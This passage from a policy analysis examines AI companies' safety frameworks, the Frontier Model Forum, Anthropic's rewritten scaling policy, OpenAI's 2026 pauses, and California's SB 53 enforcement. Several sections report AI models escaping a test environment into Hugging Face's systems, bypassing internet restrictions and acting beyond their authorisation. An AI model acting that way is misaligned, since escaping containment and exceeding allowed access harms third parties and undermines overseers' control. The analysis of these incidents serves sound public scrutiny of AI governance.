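The method can also make companies' conduct look better than it is. The average score for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92 per cent, partly because companies that make neither got the points automatically. Meta earned a child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some abuse. They chose to credit helpful steps even when a company also did things that undermined those steps.

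The evidence also ends before most of the frameworks came out, so it doesn't show whether companies follow them. But more than a year after leading developers signed a public promise, outsiders still couldn't check about half of it.

### Why Frontier Model Forum members scored higher

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores on the White House commitments, averaging 74 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the other ten companies. The paper gives the members' lowest score as 60 per cent in its introduction and 66 per cent in its results, though the members are ahead on either figure. The lower figure may come from weighting the eight commitments equally, which would put Amazon at 61 per cent.

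These scores don't show that joining the Forum made its members behave better. The Forum admits only leading developers, and the White House wrote its commitments with such companies in mind. Leading developers have more to report about testing and securing model weights than a company that mainly uses other people's models. All six members were also among the first seven companies to sign, so the effect of membership is almost impossible to separate from that of early enthusiasm. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37 per cent, but one company is too small a sample to separate the two.

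Membership also raised the score directly. Companies earned a point on one indicator if they belonged to a forum that shares information about risks, and most of those that earned it did so by belonging to this one. All six members got the point, compared with one of the other ten companies, and this difference accounts for about 3 of the 35 percentage points between the groups.

Amazon and Meta offer a better test because they joined the Forum only in May 2024. A researcher could score their disclosures before and after that date and compare the change with the change at IBM and Nvidia, which hadn't joined. If Amazon and Meta improved more, joining might have helped, though both companies also signed the Seoul commitments that month.

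### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and removed the promise to pause development unilaterally. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

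Judging by that headline, competition seems to have been the main pressure. The framework can't have required the change, though it did allow revisions, as all twelve frameworks do.

A serious argument for Anthropic's position is that if a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, it may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone safer. The Frontier Model Forum had made a similar point in 2025, warning that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company whose competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards.

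Critics of such clauses worry that companies will lower their standards together. If two developers each promise to pause only when they are well ahead of the other, neither has to pause when they are level, even if both have models they can't make safe. That is also when each has the most reason to cut corners on safety, because the race is closest.

The February version was less of a break than it first appears, because it extended an exception that Anthropic had already given itself. Under the previous version, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had reached the same level of danger without equivalent ones, since Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk.

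The rewrite is also weak evidence that the framework was only for show. A company that never meant to pause could have left the promise on its website, at least until a dangerous model required it to pause. Anthropic changed the text publicly and explained its reasons at length, which SaferAI's researchers contrast with the unexplained revisions at other companies. This suggests that Anthropic expected people to hold it to what it had written. Even so, the public lost a promise that might have mattered. To judge how much, an outsider would need to know whether Anthropic was working in February on a model that the old policy would soon have required it to stop developing.

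Fear of fines under California's SB 53 probably wasn't the main motive, because Anthropic already had a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes.

### OpenAI pauses training and shelves a model

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are better evidence of conduct because the company accepted a delay to its own work. In July its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, would reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

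OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two further delays. The company paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical, and two days later it began to release the model, giving only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities.

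The framework probably influenced these decisions, since OpenAI paused the work that lacked the safeguards required at the Critical level. But the July incident had happened only a few weeks earlier. Axios reported the two-week pause under the headline *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), which suggests the company found its existing rules inadequate. We can't tell whether OpenAI would have paused over Astra's abilities alone.

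The next pause was more clearly a response to a model's misbehaviour. In late September OpenAI said it would stop training and testing its most capable models, and stop running them with outside tools. News agencies disagree about which incident prompted it. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links the pause to a training run that month, while the Associated Press links it to the models' unexpected behaviour on US government websites over the summer.

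A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is the strongest evidence that safety checks at OpenAI can stop a product.

It is less clear that OpenAI's framework stopped it. METR lists three dangers that the framework covers: biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that exceeds its authority doesn't fit neatly into any of them, though SaferAI's researchers note that the framework also mentions models that undermine safeguards. They found promises about loss of control to be the weakest part of the safeguards across all twelve frameworks, with a median score of 6 per cent. OpenAI may have followed its framework's decision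 process even if no threshold applied, or its managers may have decided another incident would be too damaging.

Outside pressure was growing at the same time. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general asked for a court order to stop OpenAI's work on its most advanced models unless a third party oversaw it. California was already investigating the July incident but served its subpoena (a legal demand for information) only after the September pause, so the subpoena can't have caused the pause, though the investigation might have contributed.

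OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and said it was strengthening its controls and isolating its test environments better. It told CBS News that it had also reviewed its models' activity more broadly and notified the organisations affected (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

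In its framework, OpenAI promised "appropriate security controls" during development for any model rated High. Bonta claims that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. If he is right, the framework had little effect when it could have done the most good. The later pauses show that OpenAI will accept delays after a failure, but not that it would accept them to prevent one.

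The company's internal records could help to distinguish between the explanations. Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leaders, who can also decide without it. If the group recommended a pause before the July incident, or recommended one afterwards and cited a threshold, the framework would deserve more credit for the pause. If the leaders paused first and consulted the group later, the incident or fear of regulators would be the better explanation.

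### Enforcing a company's own promises

Under California's SB 53, an AI developer that breaks a promise in its framework can also be breaking the law. The law firm ZwillGen puts the penalty at up to $1 million per violation. SaferAI's researchers warn that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promises in its framework to run tests before every release and then skips them for ten small updates, a court might count one violation or ten. A promise to take "appropriate" measures would be even harder to enforce.

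The state can fine a developer for a breach only if it finds out about it. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. It expects enforcement to depend on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. Employees may be a weaker source than lawmakers intended. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects.

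Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. The July attack led OpenAI to stop some of its training, but Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, writes that the state said the attack didn't meet the new law's threshold for a report. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks the governor was wrong to veto an earlier, broader bill.

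On 16 November California sued OpenAI under more general law, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state can pursue those charges without proving that OpenAI broke its framework. The framework might still matter, because the suit accuses the company of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A published promise is a safety claim that a court can compare with what the company did. If courts accept that argument, a framework could expose the company that wrote it to more than the fines in SB 53, even in states without such a law.

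The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Observator News' *Investigaţie deschisă asupra OpenAI de procurorul general al Californiei*, relaying Reuters, describes the investigation as the first formal American enforcement action to examine AI agents that act outside their limits. Like the lawsuit, it concerns the harm that models might do, and a company could lose either case without having violated its framework.

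Outsiders will learn a little more from January 2027, when California must start publishing annual reports on safety incidents and on what employees have told the attorney general. But the state will combine the information and remove names, so the reports may show that incidents are becoming more common without showing which developer's framework failed.

California may ask for more. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and her co-authors (2026) describe SB 53 as a first step that trusts companies to design their own safeguards while the government checks their claims. They think the state needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it hears about serious incidents. On 18 November the state published recommendations for new legislation with safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader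 With Framework*).

### Inspection, sanctions and shared exposure

The nuclear operators' institute, INPO, inspected its members, who faced the threat of a regulator and would all have suffered from an accident at any one of them. All three conditions are weaker for AI developers.

| Condition | What AI developers face | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | A few promised audits, outside testing, and reports of serious incidents | Companies largely decide what outsiders see |
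| Sanctions | Fines under SB 53, and lawsuits under general law | Fines are small and breaches are hard to prove |
| Shared exposure | Investigations and new laws that affect the whole industry | A company can gain when a rival slows down |

Of the twelve companies whose frameworks SaferAI graded, only G42 and Anthropic promised roughly annual external reviews of whether they followed their frameworks. Anthropic's promise was in the version before the February rewrite. It limited the review to whether the company had followed its procedures, so the reviewer would not have judged whether the safeguards worked. Responsible Care's auditors had a similar limitation. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

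Outsiders have had more access after a failure than before one. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published reports on the July attack on Hugging Face alongside OpenAI's, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). These reports can explain the failure, but a regular inspector might have noticed the flawed test environment beforehand. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host could do such inspections if they can see unreleased models and report their findings to someone outside the company.

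The fines look small beside the cost of a delay. Even for a developer at SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Suppose keeping a promise would delay a release and cost a company $10 million, and the state has a one-in-five chance of discovering and proving a breach. The expected fine for one violation would be $200,000, so the company would save money by breaking the promise unless a court found at least 50 violations. A court order to stop work, like the one Florida requested, would be a much stronger threat and closer to what the nuclear regulator could do.

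Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer can avoid a legal risk by writing "we may pause" instead of "we will pause". SB 53 limits this by requiring every framework to cover certain subjects, including thresholds, internal governance and protection for unreleased weights, but a company can still cover them in vague language. Researchers could test for this effect by comparing the wording of frameworks before and after the law, using companies it doesn't cover as a control group.

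Shared exposure may be the condition that has changed most. Tom's Hardware reports that the incidents at OpenAI led Anthropic's chief executive to propose a coordinated slowdown. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general has asked Congress to regulate large AI models, and any such law would bind careful and careless developers alike. Each company therefore has some reason to care about how safely its rivals operate.

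AI developers also have a reason to welcome their rivals' delays, because they compete much more directly than nuclear operators did. When OpenAI holds back a model, its customers can buy from Google or Anthropic. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed the coordinated slowdown and said that laboratories should shut down if their experiments are unsafe. The company at fault would then bear the whole burden, while its competitors could continue.

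Some frameworks make the incentive worse by tying a company's standards to those of its rivals. Google DeepMind's current framework lets the company justify a release by arguing that the model adds little risk compared with competitors' models. If a competitor releases a dangerous model, DeepMind's next release becomes easier to defend. Nuclear operators had no such rule, and an unsafe plant elsewhere gave them more reason to inspect.
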